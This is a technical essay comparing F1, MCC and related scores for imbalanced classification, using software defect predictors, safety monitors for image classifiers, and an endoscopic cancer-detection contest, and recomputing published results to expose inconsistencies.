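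A larger problem is that we can't tell from a reversal which score was right. If switching from F1 to MCC changes 22% of winners, switching back changes the same 22%. Yao and Shepperd take MCC as the standard and call the F1 results "erroneous (in terms of direction)". To check that, we would need to know how many bugs each predictor missed, how many bug-free modules it sent for extra testing, and how much each kind of error harmed the project. Yao and Shepperd instead assume that both kinds of error are equally bad. If they were, the sensible score would be plain accuracy, which neither side of this dispute recommends.

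### Chicco and Jurman's example with the labels swapped

The best-known argument for preferring MCC comes from Chicco and Jurman's *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. They argue that MCC is high only when a classifier gets most of the positives and most of the negatives right, whereas accuracy and F1 can be high even when it fails on one class. In their main example, 91 of 100 people are sick. A test finds 90 of them but also calls all nine healthy people sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03.

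F1 is misleading here, because calling all 100 people sick would score 0.953, slightly more than the test's 0.947. But positives make up 91% of this group, whereas a monitor's positives are rare. To get a rare positive class from the same data, we have to count the nine healthy people as the positives. The test then has no true positives, nine misses, one false alarm and 90 true negatives. F1 drops to 0, its lowest possible value, while MCC stays at −0.03 and accuracy stays at 0.90, so accuracy is now the only misleading metric of the three.

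Two of the paper's six invented examples have rare positives, and Chicco and Jurman list F1 as informative in both. With 10 sick people in 100, a test that flags nearly everyone gets an F1 of 0.17 and an MCC of −0.19. With 11 sick people, a test that finds only two of them gets an F1 of 0.29 and an MCC of 0.31.

Positives are again common in Chicco and Jurman's real example. They trained five classifiers on gene measurements from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. Gradient boosting ranked first on MCC (0.55) and fourth on F1 (0.81), while nearest neighbors ranked first on F1 (0.87) and third on MCC (0.48). Nearest neighbors found 92% of the cancers and cleared 52% of the healthy people, compared with 85% and 69% for gradient boosting. Chicco and Jurman prefer gradient boosting because it does reasonably well on both groups, but a doctor who mostly worries about missed cancers might well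 prefer nearest neighbors. Each test set held only about 12 people, so the ranking is uncertain even with ten random splits.

Yao and Shepperd show that F1 can reward a predictor that is worse than chance. In their most extreme case, 39 of 40 modules are defective, and the predictor has an F1 of 0.93 but a Youden's J of −0.10. Their 2020 paper has a milder example with ten defective modules out of 20. A coin-toss predictor catches five and raises five false alarms, for an F1 of 0.50. Another predictor catches six and raises seven false alarms, which is worse than chance (MCC −0.10), but its F1 is 0.52. This objection to F1 is correct, and it is strongest when positives are common. At a prevalence of 1%, flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.02.

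### Two averages of precision and recall

Youden's J also requires a classifier to do well on both classes, so that requirement doesn't set MCC apart. Doolittle's 1885 formula is a better guide because it shows that MCC squared equals J times the difference between the event rate after an alarm and the event rate after no alarm. When events are rare, the second rate is close to zero, so the difference is nearly the precision. If the false-positive rate is also small, J is nearly the recall, and MCC squared should be close to precision times recall.

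Crall (2026), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves the exact version. Keep TP, FP and FN fixed and let the number of true negatives grow. Dividing the top and bottom of the MCC formula by TN gives

MCC = (TP − FP·FN/TN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(1 + FP/TN)(1 + FN/TN)].

Every fraction with TN underneath it goes to zero, which leaves

MCC → TP / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)] = √(precision × recall).

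This is the geometric mean of precision and recall, which explains why MCC levelled off near 0.9 in the example from Baygin and colleagues, where both are 0.9.

Crall was writing about object detection, in which a program draws boxes around things in a picture. The boxes it rightly didn't draw are practically uncountable, so MCC has no definite value, but it does have a definite limit as their number grows. Ecologists had noticed the same limit earlier, when measuring how often two species occur together. They didn't want a comparison of two meadow flowers to change because someone had added swamp sites where neither grows. Crall's paper also includes a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

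The limit is consistent with the earlier prevalence table, in which MCC fell towards zero as abnormal inputs became rarer, because Crall adds only normal inputs that never raise an alarm. In a real stream, more normal inputs usually bring more false alarms, which lower precision and therefore MCC. The geometric mean still approximates MCC well as prevalence falls, provided that an alarm makes an abnormal input many times more likely. For Detector C at a prevalence of 0.1%, the geometric mean is 0.197 and the MCC is 0.194.

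F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two numbers. It can be written as

F1 = √(precision × recall) × [√(precision × recall) / ((precision + recall)/2)].

The factor in square brackets is the geometric mean of precision and recall divided by their ordinary average. It equals 1 when precision and recall are equal and gets smaller as they move apart. So for rare alarms, F1 is roughly MCC with a penalty for unequal precision and recall.

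This is why the two scores disagree about Detectors A and C. A's precision and recall are both 0.50, so its geometric and harmonic means are also 0.50. C has precision 0.30 and recall 0.95, so its geometric mean is 0.534, above A's, and its harmonic mean is 0.456, below A's. C makes 95 catches and raises 222 false alarms. With that many catches, it beats A on MCC if it raises no more than 262 false alarms, but it would have to raise fewer than 185 to beat A on F1.

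MCC doesn't favor detectors that catch more, because neither mean changes if precision and recall trade places. A detector that catches only 30 of the 100 abnormal inputs but raises just two false alarms has an F1 of 0.455 and an MCC of 0.528. C's scores are practically the same, at 0.456 and 0.527, although C misses five abnormal inputs and this detector misses 70. One of Yao and Shepperd's complaints about F1 is that classifiers with very different properties can get the same score, which is equally true of MCC.

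### How far F1 determines MCC

Real data sets have finite numbers of true negatives, and in defect prediction the positives often aren't rare at all. Lavazza and Morasca (2022), in *Comparing φ and the F-measure as performance metrics for software-related classifications*, worked out what happens at any prevalence. (φ is another name for MCC.) With p for the prevalence, their formula is

MCC = √recall · (precision − p) / √[(1 − p)(precision − p·recall)].

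It reduces to the geometric mean as p goes to zero with precision and recall fixed. A given F1 can come from many combinations of precision and recall, so it allows a range of MCC values, and Lavazza and Morasca derive the ends of that range. For an F1 of 0.40, they are:

| Prevalence | Lowest MCC | Highest MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 50% | −0.58 | 0.38 |

When 50% of cases are positive, a predictor with an F1 of 0.40 could be anything from fairly useful to usually wrong. When only 1% or 5% are positive, the same F1 determines MCC to within about 0.12. Lavazza and Morasca conclude that F1 and MCC tend to rank classifiers alike when positives are rare, and that F1 should be used only then.

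"Tend to" is the right wording because the range never closes completely. As prevalence approaches zero, it settles at 0.40 to 0.50, reflecting the difference between the two means. Lavazza and Morasca also give the F1 a detector needs to be certain of beating a rival on MCC. Against a rival with an F1 of 0.60, that threshold is 0.663 at a prevalence of 5% and 0.783 at 50%. With Detector C as the rival, the formula gives about 0.55. Detector A's F1 is only 0.50, so its lead over C on F1 did not guarantee a higher MCC.

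This result helps explain a puzzling finding in Yao and Shepperd's 2020 paper. They expected imbalance to cause the disagreements between F1 and MCC, since critics usually describe F1 as a poor score for imbalanced data. Across 112 data sets, they found little relationship between imbalance and disagreement, and if anything disagreements were more likely where about half the modules were defective. The formula predicts roughly this pattern for data in which defective modules are usually the minority.

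Lavazza and Morasca's own data show a similar pattern. They built 837 classifiers from 70 data sets, in which the share of defective modules ranged from 0.7% to 98.8%. F1 and MCC gave practically the same information when that share was between 2.5% and 7.5%, but when it was around 75%, one classifier had an F1 of 0.77 and an MCC of 0.23. Only two data sets fell in the first group and three in the second, but the formulas don't depend on these comparisons.

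Lavazza and Morasca also re-examined published comparisons. In 2012, Li and colleagues reported that a method called CoForest had a higher F1 than several other methods on five of six projects. They also reported precision and recall, which let Lavazza and Morasca calculate MCC. The last column of this table adds the F1 that a team would get by flagging every module.

| Project | Defective | F1, CoForest / naive Bayes | MCC, CoForest / naive Bayes | F1 if everything is flagged |
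|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDT.Core | 54% | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.41 | 0.70 |
| SWT | 25% | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Eclipse 2.0 | 39% | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Eclipse 3.0 | 63% | 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Xalan | 46% | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.12 / 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Lucene | 60% | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.09 / 0.30 | 0.75 |

Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, has the higher MCC on all six projects. The last column suggests that F1 is the score to distrust here. CoForest does worse than flagging everything on three projects, and naive Bayes does worse on five, even though its labels clearly carry information. (On a project where most modules are defective, testing everything might be a reasonable plan. It just doesn't need a predictor.)

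When a paper reports only F1 and the share of defective modules, readers can use the range formula to find the possible values of MCC, but they can't calculate its exact value. In a 2020 study by Deng and colleagues, one method had an F1 of 0.638 on both the Xerces and Lucene projects. About 15% of the Xerces modules were defective, so the method's MCC on that project must lie between 0.57 and 0.65. (Lavazza and Morasca print 0.61 as the upper end, but their formula gives 0.65.) In Lucene, 62% of the modules were defective, so the MCC could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.50.

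With recall and the class sizes as well, a reader can recover all four counts. Lavazza and Morasca demonstrate this on a predictor of their own, tested on 43 modules of which 16 were defective. Its F1 was 0.88 and its recall 0.94:

- precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.83
- TP = 0.94 × 16 = 15, so FN = 1
- FP = 15 × (1 − 0.83) / 0.83 = 3, so TN = 27 − 3 = 24

The MCC is then 0.81. They recommend that authors report the four counts, and Yao and Shepperd recommend the same.

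MCC, like F1, can react more strongly to misses than to false alarms, so Lavazza and Morasca's argument that MCC treats the two equally doesn't hold up. The MCC formula is symmetric in FN and FP if TP and TN stay fixed, but on a given test set every extra miss also removes a hit, as Lavazza and Morasca point out for F1. Ten more misses would lower Detector A's MCC from 0.495 to 0.416, while ten more false alarms would lower it only to 0.471. The figures for F1 are almost the same, 0.421 and 0.476.

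### Does MCC deteriorate when positives are rare?

In *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020), Zhu reports that MCC "deteriorates seriously" on imbalanced data and concludes that it is unsuitable for measuring accuracy there.

MCC does fall, but Detector C's F1 fell further in the earlier prevalence table, so the objection is no reason to go back to F1. The fall in MCC also reflects a real problem, because precision drops too, and whoever has to answer C's alarms is much worse off even though the detector hasn't changed. The objection is stronger when someone compares MCC values from data sets with different prevalences, and for that case Chicco and his co-authors recommended J instead.

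*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* warns that MCC can become unstable under extreme imbalance because it depends on a threshold. F1 has the same weakness. If a test set has only ten abnormal inputs, moving the threshold past one of them changes recall by 0.1.

AUROC avoids the choice of threshold, but it can still mislead. Lavazza, Morasca and Rotoloni (2025), in *Software Defect Prediction evaluation*, conclude that on very imbalanced data MCC appears over-pessimistic and AUROC over-optimistic. They compare two defect models for a project in which 11.4% of modules are defective. The first uses the average complexity of a module's methods and has an AUROC of 0.738, while the second uses the number of outside modules it depends on and has an AUROC of 0.668. But the first model's lead comes from thresholds at which it flags more than 11.4% of the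 sound modules, a higher false positive rate than flagging 11.4% of modules at random would give. If we keep only the thresholds that beat such random flagging on both recall and false positive rate, the second model covers 20.5% of the remaining area and the first only 7.3%.

A team with limited time for testing would therefore want the model with the low AUROC. But the 11.4% cut-off is a convention, and a team able to test a third of its modules might choose the other model.

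### Thresholds and model selection

Comparing F1 and MCC at a single threshold also mixes how well a detector ranks its inputs with where its threshold was set. In *The MCC-F1 curve*, Cao, Chicco and Hoffman (2020) propose rescaling MCC to run from 0 to 1 and plotting it against F1 for every threshold. They suggest using the threshold whose point lies closest to a perfect score on both. The plot is useful for checking whether the metrics disagree at only a few thresholds. The suggested threshold is harder to justify, because the distance doesn't account for the cost of a missed bug or a false alarm.

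The best threshold also moves with prevalence. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) ran simulations with prevalences from one in 100 down to one in a million. In one setting, the threshold with the highest F1 rose from about 0.55 to about 0.99. The best thresholds for MCC and balanced accuracy shifted too. The paper treats these shifts as a defect of the scores. Some movement seems right to me, because evidence that justifies an alarm when one input in 100 is abnormal is far too weak when only one in a million is.

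A team that tunes its threshold on a test set with 1% abnormal inputs will probably need to change it for a stream where such inputs are much rarer.

*SoftMCC* (Canay, 2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which MCC and summaries of precision and recall were often more reliable on imbalanced data than accuracy or AUROC alone. Canay then tested how much the choice of score matters when a team picks one model from several candidates. The experiment covered 18 imbalanced settings, each with 12 random splits of the data. In every split, Canay used each of seven scores to select a model from the same candidates, then measured the selected model's MCC on held-out data.

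One of the seven was a new score, SoftMCC, which calculates the four counts from predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. A defective module with a predicted probability of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the true positives and 0.4 to the misses, so no threshold is needed. SoftMCC ranked the candidates more consistently from split to split than MCC at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and this difference remained when Canay grouped related data sets together. However, the models it selected were no better overall. Canay found no significant difference between the selection methods across the data sets (p = 0.117), even though judging the models by MCC could have favoured scores related to it.

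## Three safety monitors for image classifiers and their conflicting scores

F1 and MCC sometimes rank two software defect predictors differently. The conflict can go further for safety monitors of image classifiers, where one score can suggest that a monitor works while another suggests that it doesn't work at all.

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. If a classifier for traffic signs receives a photograph of a frog, it will still label it as a traffic sign. A safety monitor runs beside the classifier and raises an alarm when a picture looks unfamiliar, so the car or drone using the classifier can ignore the label.

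Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021) evaluated three safety monitors on 79 test sets in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. The abnormal images were of five kinds: categories the classifier had never learned, noise, anomalies, distributional shifts (the same objects under changed conditions) and adversarial attacks (small alterations meant to fool a classifier). The monitors date from about 2018 to 2020, but their conflicting scores are still instructive.

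### How the monitors decide

ALOOC, an adversarially learned one-class classifier, examines the image itself. It consists of two networks trained only on normal images. The first redraws the image, and the second scores how much the result looks like a normal image. The first network redraws familiar kinds of image well and others badly, so a low score raises an alarm.

Outside-the-Box (OOB) examines an inner layer of the classifier, which represents each image as a list of numbers. For each category, OOB finds the smallest and largest value of each number across that category's training images. These limits form a box with one dimension per number. OOB can also divide a category's images into clusters and give each cluster a smaller box. It raises an alarm if a new image's numbers fall outside all the boxes for the category that the classifier chose.

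ODIN examines the classifier's output. A classifier normally ends by converting one raw score per category into probabilities. ODIN first divides the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, and slightly alters the image to make the classifier more confident. Both steps tend to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. If the highest probability is below a threshold, ODIN raises an alarm.

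### Good and bad scores for the same monitor

The 2021 benchmark reported FPR, FNR, precision, MCC and a score labeled micro-F1. Many of its images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. ODIN missed 81% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack, and its MCC was 0.06, barely above chance. Its "F1" in the same test was 0.62, which looks respectable.

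In another test, the normal images were German traffic signs (GTSRB) and the abnormal ones were Belgian (BTSC). ODIN missed none of the Belgian signs, so it looked perfect by FNR alone. But it also raised an alarm on 99% of the German signs, so its Youden's J was about 0.01. When a monitor has no misses, its MCC can't exceed the square root of 1 − FPR, which is about 0.1 here, regardless of the proportion of abnormal images.

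Ferreira and colleagues compared the monitors on MCC, found no significant difference, and concluded that the three were no more accurate than a random monitor. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, since noisy data can also hide a real difference. Some of the MCC values also seem wrong.

### Checking the table by arithmetic

The scores in the benchmark's table depend on one another, so a reader can check them against each other. Because the published figures are rounded, the results below are inferences, not proof of errors.

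With a recall of 0.19, ODIN's alarm-class F1 on the attacked images can't exceed 2 × 0.19/1.19, or 0.32, even if every alarm is correct, so its reported 0.62 must be another kind of F1. The column is labeled micro-F1, which would equal accuracy, but its values match support-weighted F1. For example, a test set with 30% attacked images and an FPR of 14% reproduces both the MCC of 0.06 and a support-weighted F1 of 0.62, while accuracy would be 0.66. On that test set, ODIN's alarm-class F1 would be only about 0.25, and most of the 0.62 would come from normal images it correctly left unflagged.

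The table also lets us recover the prevalence in each test set. Solving the earlier formula for precision gives

p = precision·FPR / [precision·FPR + (1 − precision)·TPR].

For Detector C, the rounded values 0.30, 0.022 and 0.95 give 0.98%, close to the true 1%. Monitors that label the same images should give the same p. But with German signs as the normal images and CIFAR-10 photographs as the abnormal ones, p is about 0.79 for two monitors and 0.17 for the third.

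Rounding can distort p badly when FPR or 1 − precision is only 0.01 or 0.02. But the odds of an abnormal image differ by a factor of 18 between the two values, and rounding seems unlikely to explain a difference that large. The third monitor may have received a different mix of images, or someone may have swapped its positive and negative classes, which would turn 0.79 into 0.21.

A different mix would make the third monitor's precision and F1 incomparable with those of the other two, because both scores depend on prevalence.

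ALOOC has the same FPR (0), FNR (0.29) and precision (1) on rotated CIFAR-10 images as on German signs with added snow. But its MCC is 0.0 on the rotated images and 0.81 on the snowy signs.

The formula for prevalence gives 0/0 here, but MCC can take its place. When there are no false alarms,

MCC = √[recall·(1 − p) / (1 − p·recall)].

An MCC of 0.81 then implies that about 22% of the images were snowy, or between 17% and 27% allowing for rounding. The MCC would round to 0.0 only if fewer than about one image in a thousand were normal.

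A simpler explanation is that the rotated test set had no normal images. Every alarm would then be correct, so precision would be 1, while FPR and MCC would be undefined, and undefined values are often printed as 0. If so, the 0.0 does not measure ALOOC's performance, since ALOOC caught 71% of the rotated images and could not have raised a false alarm. Each undefined value that entered the comparison as a zero would also have made the monitors look more like a random one. It is unclear how many of the 79 test sets this affects.

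### Abnormal images or wrong answers?

The benchmark's second test measured whether a monitor helps the whole system, which depends less on whether an image is unusual than on whether the classifier gets it wrong. For example, if the classifier recognizes a Belgian stop sign, which looks much like a German one, an alarm counts as a correct detection in the first test but a false alarm in the second.

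Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the second kind of test should replace the first. They note that "abnormal" has no clear boundary. In one of their examples, a classifier's accuracy falls from 93.7% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at successive levels of added brightness.

These accuracies also show how well a flawless detector of abnormal images would separate the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. Suppose half the images are ordinary, half have the mildest of the three brightness changes, and the monitor flags exactly the brightened half. It then catches 76% of the classifier's mistakes, because the other 24% occur on ordinary images. It also rejects 46% of the classifier's correct answers. Its F1 and MCC for finding abnormal images are both 1.

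Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of check on 27 sets of abnormal images and two network designs. When the abnormal images came from unfamiliar categories, which the classifier always gets wrong, a perfect detector of abnormal images still had a median recall below 0.93 for the classifier's mistakes. Recall was lower when the images were abnormal because of changed conditions or attacks.

In a further comparison of six real monitors, the rankings depended on the task. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for the classifier's mistakes, but not for abnormal images. Leaving training images the classifier got wrong out of the boxes raised the monitor's average recall for mistakes from 0.75 to 0.77 and left average precision at 0.68.

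Researchers continue to publish benchmarks of abnormal images, such as *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026). A monitor's rank on these benchmarks is weak evidence of how many of the classifier's wrong answers it will stop.

Even a monitor that separates right answers from wrong ones needs a threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, ran 864 experiments covering 24 monitors, nine kinds of threat and four ways of assembling the tuning data. They first chose the threshold with the highest F1, and in 116 experiments the resulting monitor rejected every test image.

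As with the defect predictors, flagging everything gives a high F1 when positives are common. If the classifier gets 80% of the tuning images wrong, flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.89, which may be hard for a real monitor to beat.

Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. They duplicated images of the rarer class before computing F1, and separately replaced F1 with the geometric mean of recall and the true-negative rate, which is 0 for a monitor that flags everything. F1 with duplication gave higher recall, and the geometric mean gave fewer false alarms. They advise choosing between them based on what the system needs.

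The best thresholds came from tuning data that contained the same threat as the test. This is a problem because such a monitor is meant to catch threats that nobody foresaw. When the tuning data lacked the tested threat, adding a collection of unrelated threats didn't make up for it. Tuning on ordinary images alone with the geometric mean worked better when the threat was unknown.

### Safety gained and availability lost

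Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of what a monitor does for the system around it:

- safety gain: the hazard that the monitor removes
- residual hazard: the hazard that remains with the monitor in place
- availability cost: the useful work that the system loses because of the monitor

In their general form, these metrics are differences between expected rewards. Safety gain, for example, is the system's safety reward with the monitor minus its safety reward without it. To define the rewards, designers must specify what counts as harm and what counts as lost work.

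The simplest definition treats every wrong answer as equally dangerous and every rejected correct answer as equally costly. Let p be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and call those inputs the positives. Then

- safety gain = TP/n = p·recall
- residual hazard = FN/n = p·FNR
- availability cost = FP/n = (1 − p)·FPR,

where n is the number of inputs. The first two add up to p, so the three figures are enough to recover all four counts as shares of n. The measures contain the same information as recall, FPR and prevalence, in units that are easier to relate to the system.

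In one of the paper's experiments, two monitors checked a CIFAR-10 classifier's answers on images, some with altered brightness. One monitor used features from a separate network and had a safety gain of 0.184, a residual hazard of 0.140 and an availability cost of 0.304. The other used the classifier's own features and scored 0.074, 0.251 and 0.154 on the same metrics. The second monitor did no better than random alarms, although its lower safety gain and availability cost make it look like a cautious alternative. Dividing its safety gain by the share of wrong answers gives a recall of 23%, and dividing its availability cost by the share of right answers gives an FPR of 23%, so it flagged wrong answers no more often than right ones.

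Guerin and colleagues point out that the simple definition ignores differences in harm. For example, misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 is much worse than misreading a limit of 30 as 20. In two further experiments, they replaced the simple definition with one closer to what the system does, and both monitors scored worse.

The first was a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and an emergency brake. Its monitor stopped the car when an image had too little contrast or detected objects appeared implausibly. Scored frame by frame, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. These correspond to a recall of 76%, an FPR of about 9%, an F1 of 0.75 and an MCC of 0.67.

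When the researchers counted accidents and driving time instead, the safety gain and the residual hazard were both 0.075, so the monitor prevented half the accidents. The availability cost was 0.80, meaning the monitor reduced the car's availability by 80%.

Much of the difference probably arises because each simulation had 220 frames in which a false alarm could occur, and one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the simulation. If each frame independently had a 9% chance of a false alarm, the first would come after about 11 frames on average. The estimate of accidents prevented is also rough. The 15% of simulations with an accident amount to about eight of 53, and the monitor prevented about four of those accidents. A 95% confidence interval for the share prevented runs from roughly 16% to 84%.

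The second experiment involved a drone that had to make an emergency landing. The monitor rechecked possible landing zones in a sharper image and rejected those that seemed to include roads or buildings. It appears to have rejected about 80% of the unsafe zones. But comparing where the drone landed with and without the monitor gave a safety gain of 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. If the monitor rejected a safe zone and there was no other, the drone would open a parachute wherever it was. A false alarm can therefore be dangerous in this system, and no score with a fixed definition of a false alarm would capture that danger.

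*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes other tests that run the same scenario with and without a monitor, then count the dangerous events the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions. *Monitizer* (2024), a software tool with a library of 19 monitors, 9 datasets and 15 networks, tunes a monitor for whatever objective the user specifies. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluated a monitor for self-driving cars by safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

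### Finding runways in 2026

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the same three measures to a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The program made a mistake on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, partly because the researchers required a close match between the predicted and true outlines.

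They tried three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range for a normal approach. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images. The third was a box monitor, like OOB, on the layer just before the output.

The published measures let us recover the more familiar scores. Positives here are images on which the program was wrong.

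| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Recall | FPR | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position | 0.046 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Box monitor | 0.040 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| All three together | 0.097 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Reject everything | 0.202 | 0.798 | 100% | 100% | 0.34 | undefined |

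The combination scores higher than the box monitor on F1 but lower on MCC. Rejecting every image scores higher on F1 than either of them, just as flagging every module scored higher on F1 than some of the defect predictors.

Dario and colleagues report that the combination correctly rejected about half the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. That is accurate, but the combination rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. On these images, the monitors for flight position and image properties did little better than chance. Their recall exceeded their FPR by about 3 and 1.5 percentage points, each with a standard error of about 2 points even if the images were independent, which they probably weren't, since they came from 79 runways. The box monitor's recall exceeded its FPR by about 12 points, which is a much clearer difference.

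The paper also takes the nearly additive gains as a sign that the monitors complement each other, but statistically independent alarms would produce nearly additive gains too. Three independent monitors with these recalls would together catch 51% of the errors, slightly more than the 48% observed.

The monitor of image properties had a much larger effect when the researchers corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise or changes in brightness. Under the heaviest noise, its safety gain was 0.816, its residual hazard was zero and its availability cost was 0.184. The gain and the cost add up to 1, which means that the monitor rejected every image. The same is true of five of the 15 combinations of corruption and severity.

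In those five cases, the monitor detected corrupted images perfectly but had a J of 0 for detecting the program's mistakes. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice. That seems reasonable for heavy noise, where the program was wrong on 82% of images, but less so for the lightest noise, where the monitor rejected nearly everything although the program was right on 68% of images. They conclude that these monitors still leave availability too low for safety-critical use.

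### Two exchanged columns in a replication

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, set out to reproduce published results for monitors that predict a classifier's mistakes. They compared three tools:

- SelfChecker estimates, for several inner layers, which category the image most resembles at that layer. It raises an alarm if most of the layers disagree with the final answer.
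- DeepInfer works backward from the output to derive conditions that the input should satisfy, then counts how many of them a new input violates.
- Prophecy learns decision trees that separate right answers from wrong ones by the activity of the network's neurons, and lets the layers vote.

Earlier papers on these tools had defined positives and negatives inconsistently. Pinconschi and colleagues noticed that two columns in the original DeepInfer paper seemed to be reversed. They therefore used one definition for all three tools, counting the classifier's mistakes as positives, and chose MCC as their main score, partly because swapping the classes does not change it.

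Under that definition, false positives and true negatives should add up to the number of answers the classifier got right, which is 8,045 of 10,000 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The published counts for DeepInfer are 3,938 true positives, 1,492 false positives, 4,107 true negatives and 463 false negatives. Its false positives and true negatives add up to 5,599, but its true positives and true negatives add up to 8,045. Prophecy's true positives and true negatives also add up to 8,045 (91 + 7,954). In every row for these two tools, true positives plus true negatives equal the number of answers the classifier got right.

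The true and false positives were most likely swapped. Three of the DeepInfer rows support this. In those rows the tool raised no alarms, and the true and false negatives match the classifier's right and wrong answers, as they should. So the two columns for inputs without an alarm seem correct, and the mix-up must be in the two columns for alarms.

MCC does not correct for this mistake. Exchanging TP with FP makes the score depend mostly on the classifier, unlike swapping the classes, which exchanges TP with TN and FP with FN and leaves MCC unchanged. If the classifier's accuracy is a, a monitor that raises alarms by coin toss gets an MCC of about 2a − 1 from the exchanged counts. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that is 0.61, close to DeepInfer's published MCC of 0.626.

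DeepInfer's published scores are also close to the coin toss's for the classifiers that predict which customers will accept a bank's offer. On nine of these classifiers, with accuracies of 80% to 82%, the coin toss would score 0.60 to 0.64, and DeepInfer scores 0.58 to 0.64. On two others, with an accuracy of 49%, the coin toss would score −0.02, and DeepInfer scores −0.02 and −0.03.

Putting the columns back gives these results for CIFAR-10:

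| Tool | Published MCC | Mistakes caught | Right answers flagged | Corrected MCC | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 0.68 | 64% | 3% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| DeepInfer | 0.63 | 76% | 49% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Prophecy | 0.06 | 10% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 0.50 | 73% | 19% | 0.47 | 0.58 |

SelfChecker's counts for CIFAR-10 fit the definition and need no correction. On the corrected counts, SelfChecker is far ahead, although Pinconschi and colleagues wrote that it and DeepInfer performed equally well on the images. DeepInfer and the ordinary version of Prophecy have nearly the same MCC, even though DeepInfer flags about half of the classifier's correct answers and Prophecy misses nine in ten of its mistakes. DeepInfer's F1 is clearly higher than Prophecy's.

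The correction matters even more for the 29 classifiers of tabular data, which cover bank customers, credit risks, house prices and diabetes. DeepInfer had the best published average, an MCC of 0.41, compared with 0.31 for Prophecy. With the columns restored, Prophecy averages 0.21 and DeepInfer −0.05, which is no better than chance. (Both averages for DeepInfer count the three classifiers without alarms as 0, as the paper does.)

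SelfChecker's published average on the same classifiers is 0.33, but the positives in those rows don't match the classifiers' mistakes. The first bank classifier made 202 mistakes on its 1,058 test customers, while SelfChecker's row for it contains 538 positives. The rows for the other bank classifiers also contain 538, however many mistakes those classifiers made. These positives are probably all the customers of one class. If so, the scores measure how well SelfChecker's alarms match that class and can't be compared with the other two tools' scores.

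## Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus: scores at one case in a hundred

The test sets for image-classifier monitors often contained a far higher share of abnormal images than occurs in use. Medical test sets tend to have the same problem, and the organizers of RARE25, a 2025 contest for cancer detectors, designed their scoring to account for it.

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus that develops with chronic acid reflux and raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the lining for early cancer or high-grade precancerous change. Images of either count as cancerous here. According to RARE26's *Overview & Goals*, a page for the contest's 2026 edition, treatment at this early stage succeeds in over 90% of patients in the long term, while only about 15% of patients with advanced cancer survive five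 years. But the early signs are subtle, and roughly one case in a hundred has them.

### Scoring at 100 to 1

Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (CADe stands for computer-aided detection). Eleven teams from seven countries reached the final round. The organizers gave them 3,095 training images, 158 of them cancerous, and tested their detectors on a hidden set of 23,176 normal and 3,232 cancerous images.

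The hidden set has only about seven normal images for each cancerous one. To get a realistic mix, the organizers kept all the normal images and drew about 232 cancerous ones at random, with replacement, so that normal images outnumbered cancerous ones 100 to 1. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and ranked the teams by their median score.

The contest scored detectors by their precision at 90% recall. For each detector, the organizers found the threshold at which it flagged 90% of the cancerous images, then calculated what share of its alarms were correct. The contest's design document, EndoVis' *Endoscopic Vision Challenge 2025* (2025), explains that high recall matters because a missed tumour may go untreated, and that precision matters because false alarms lead to unnecessary tests.

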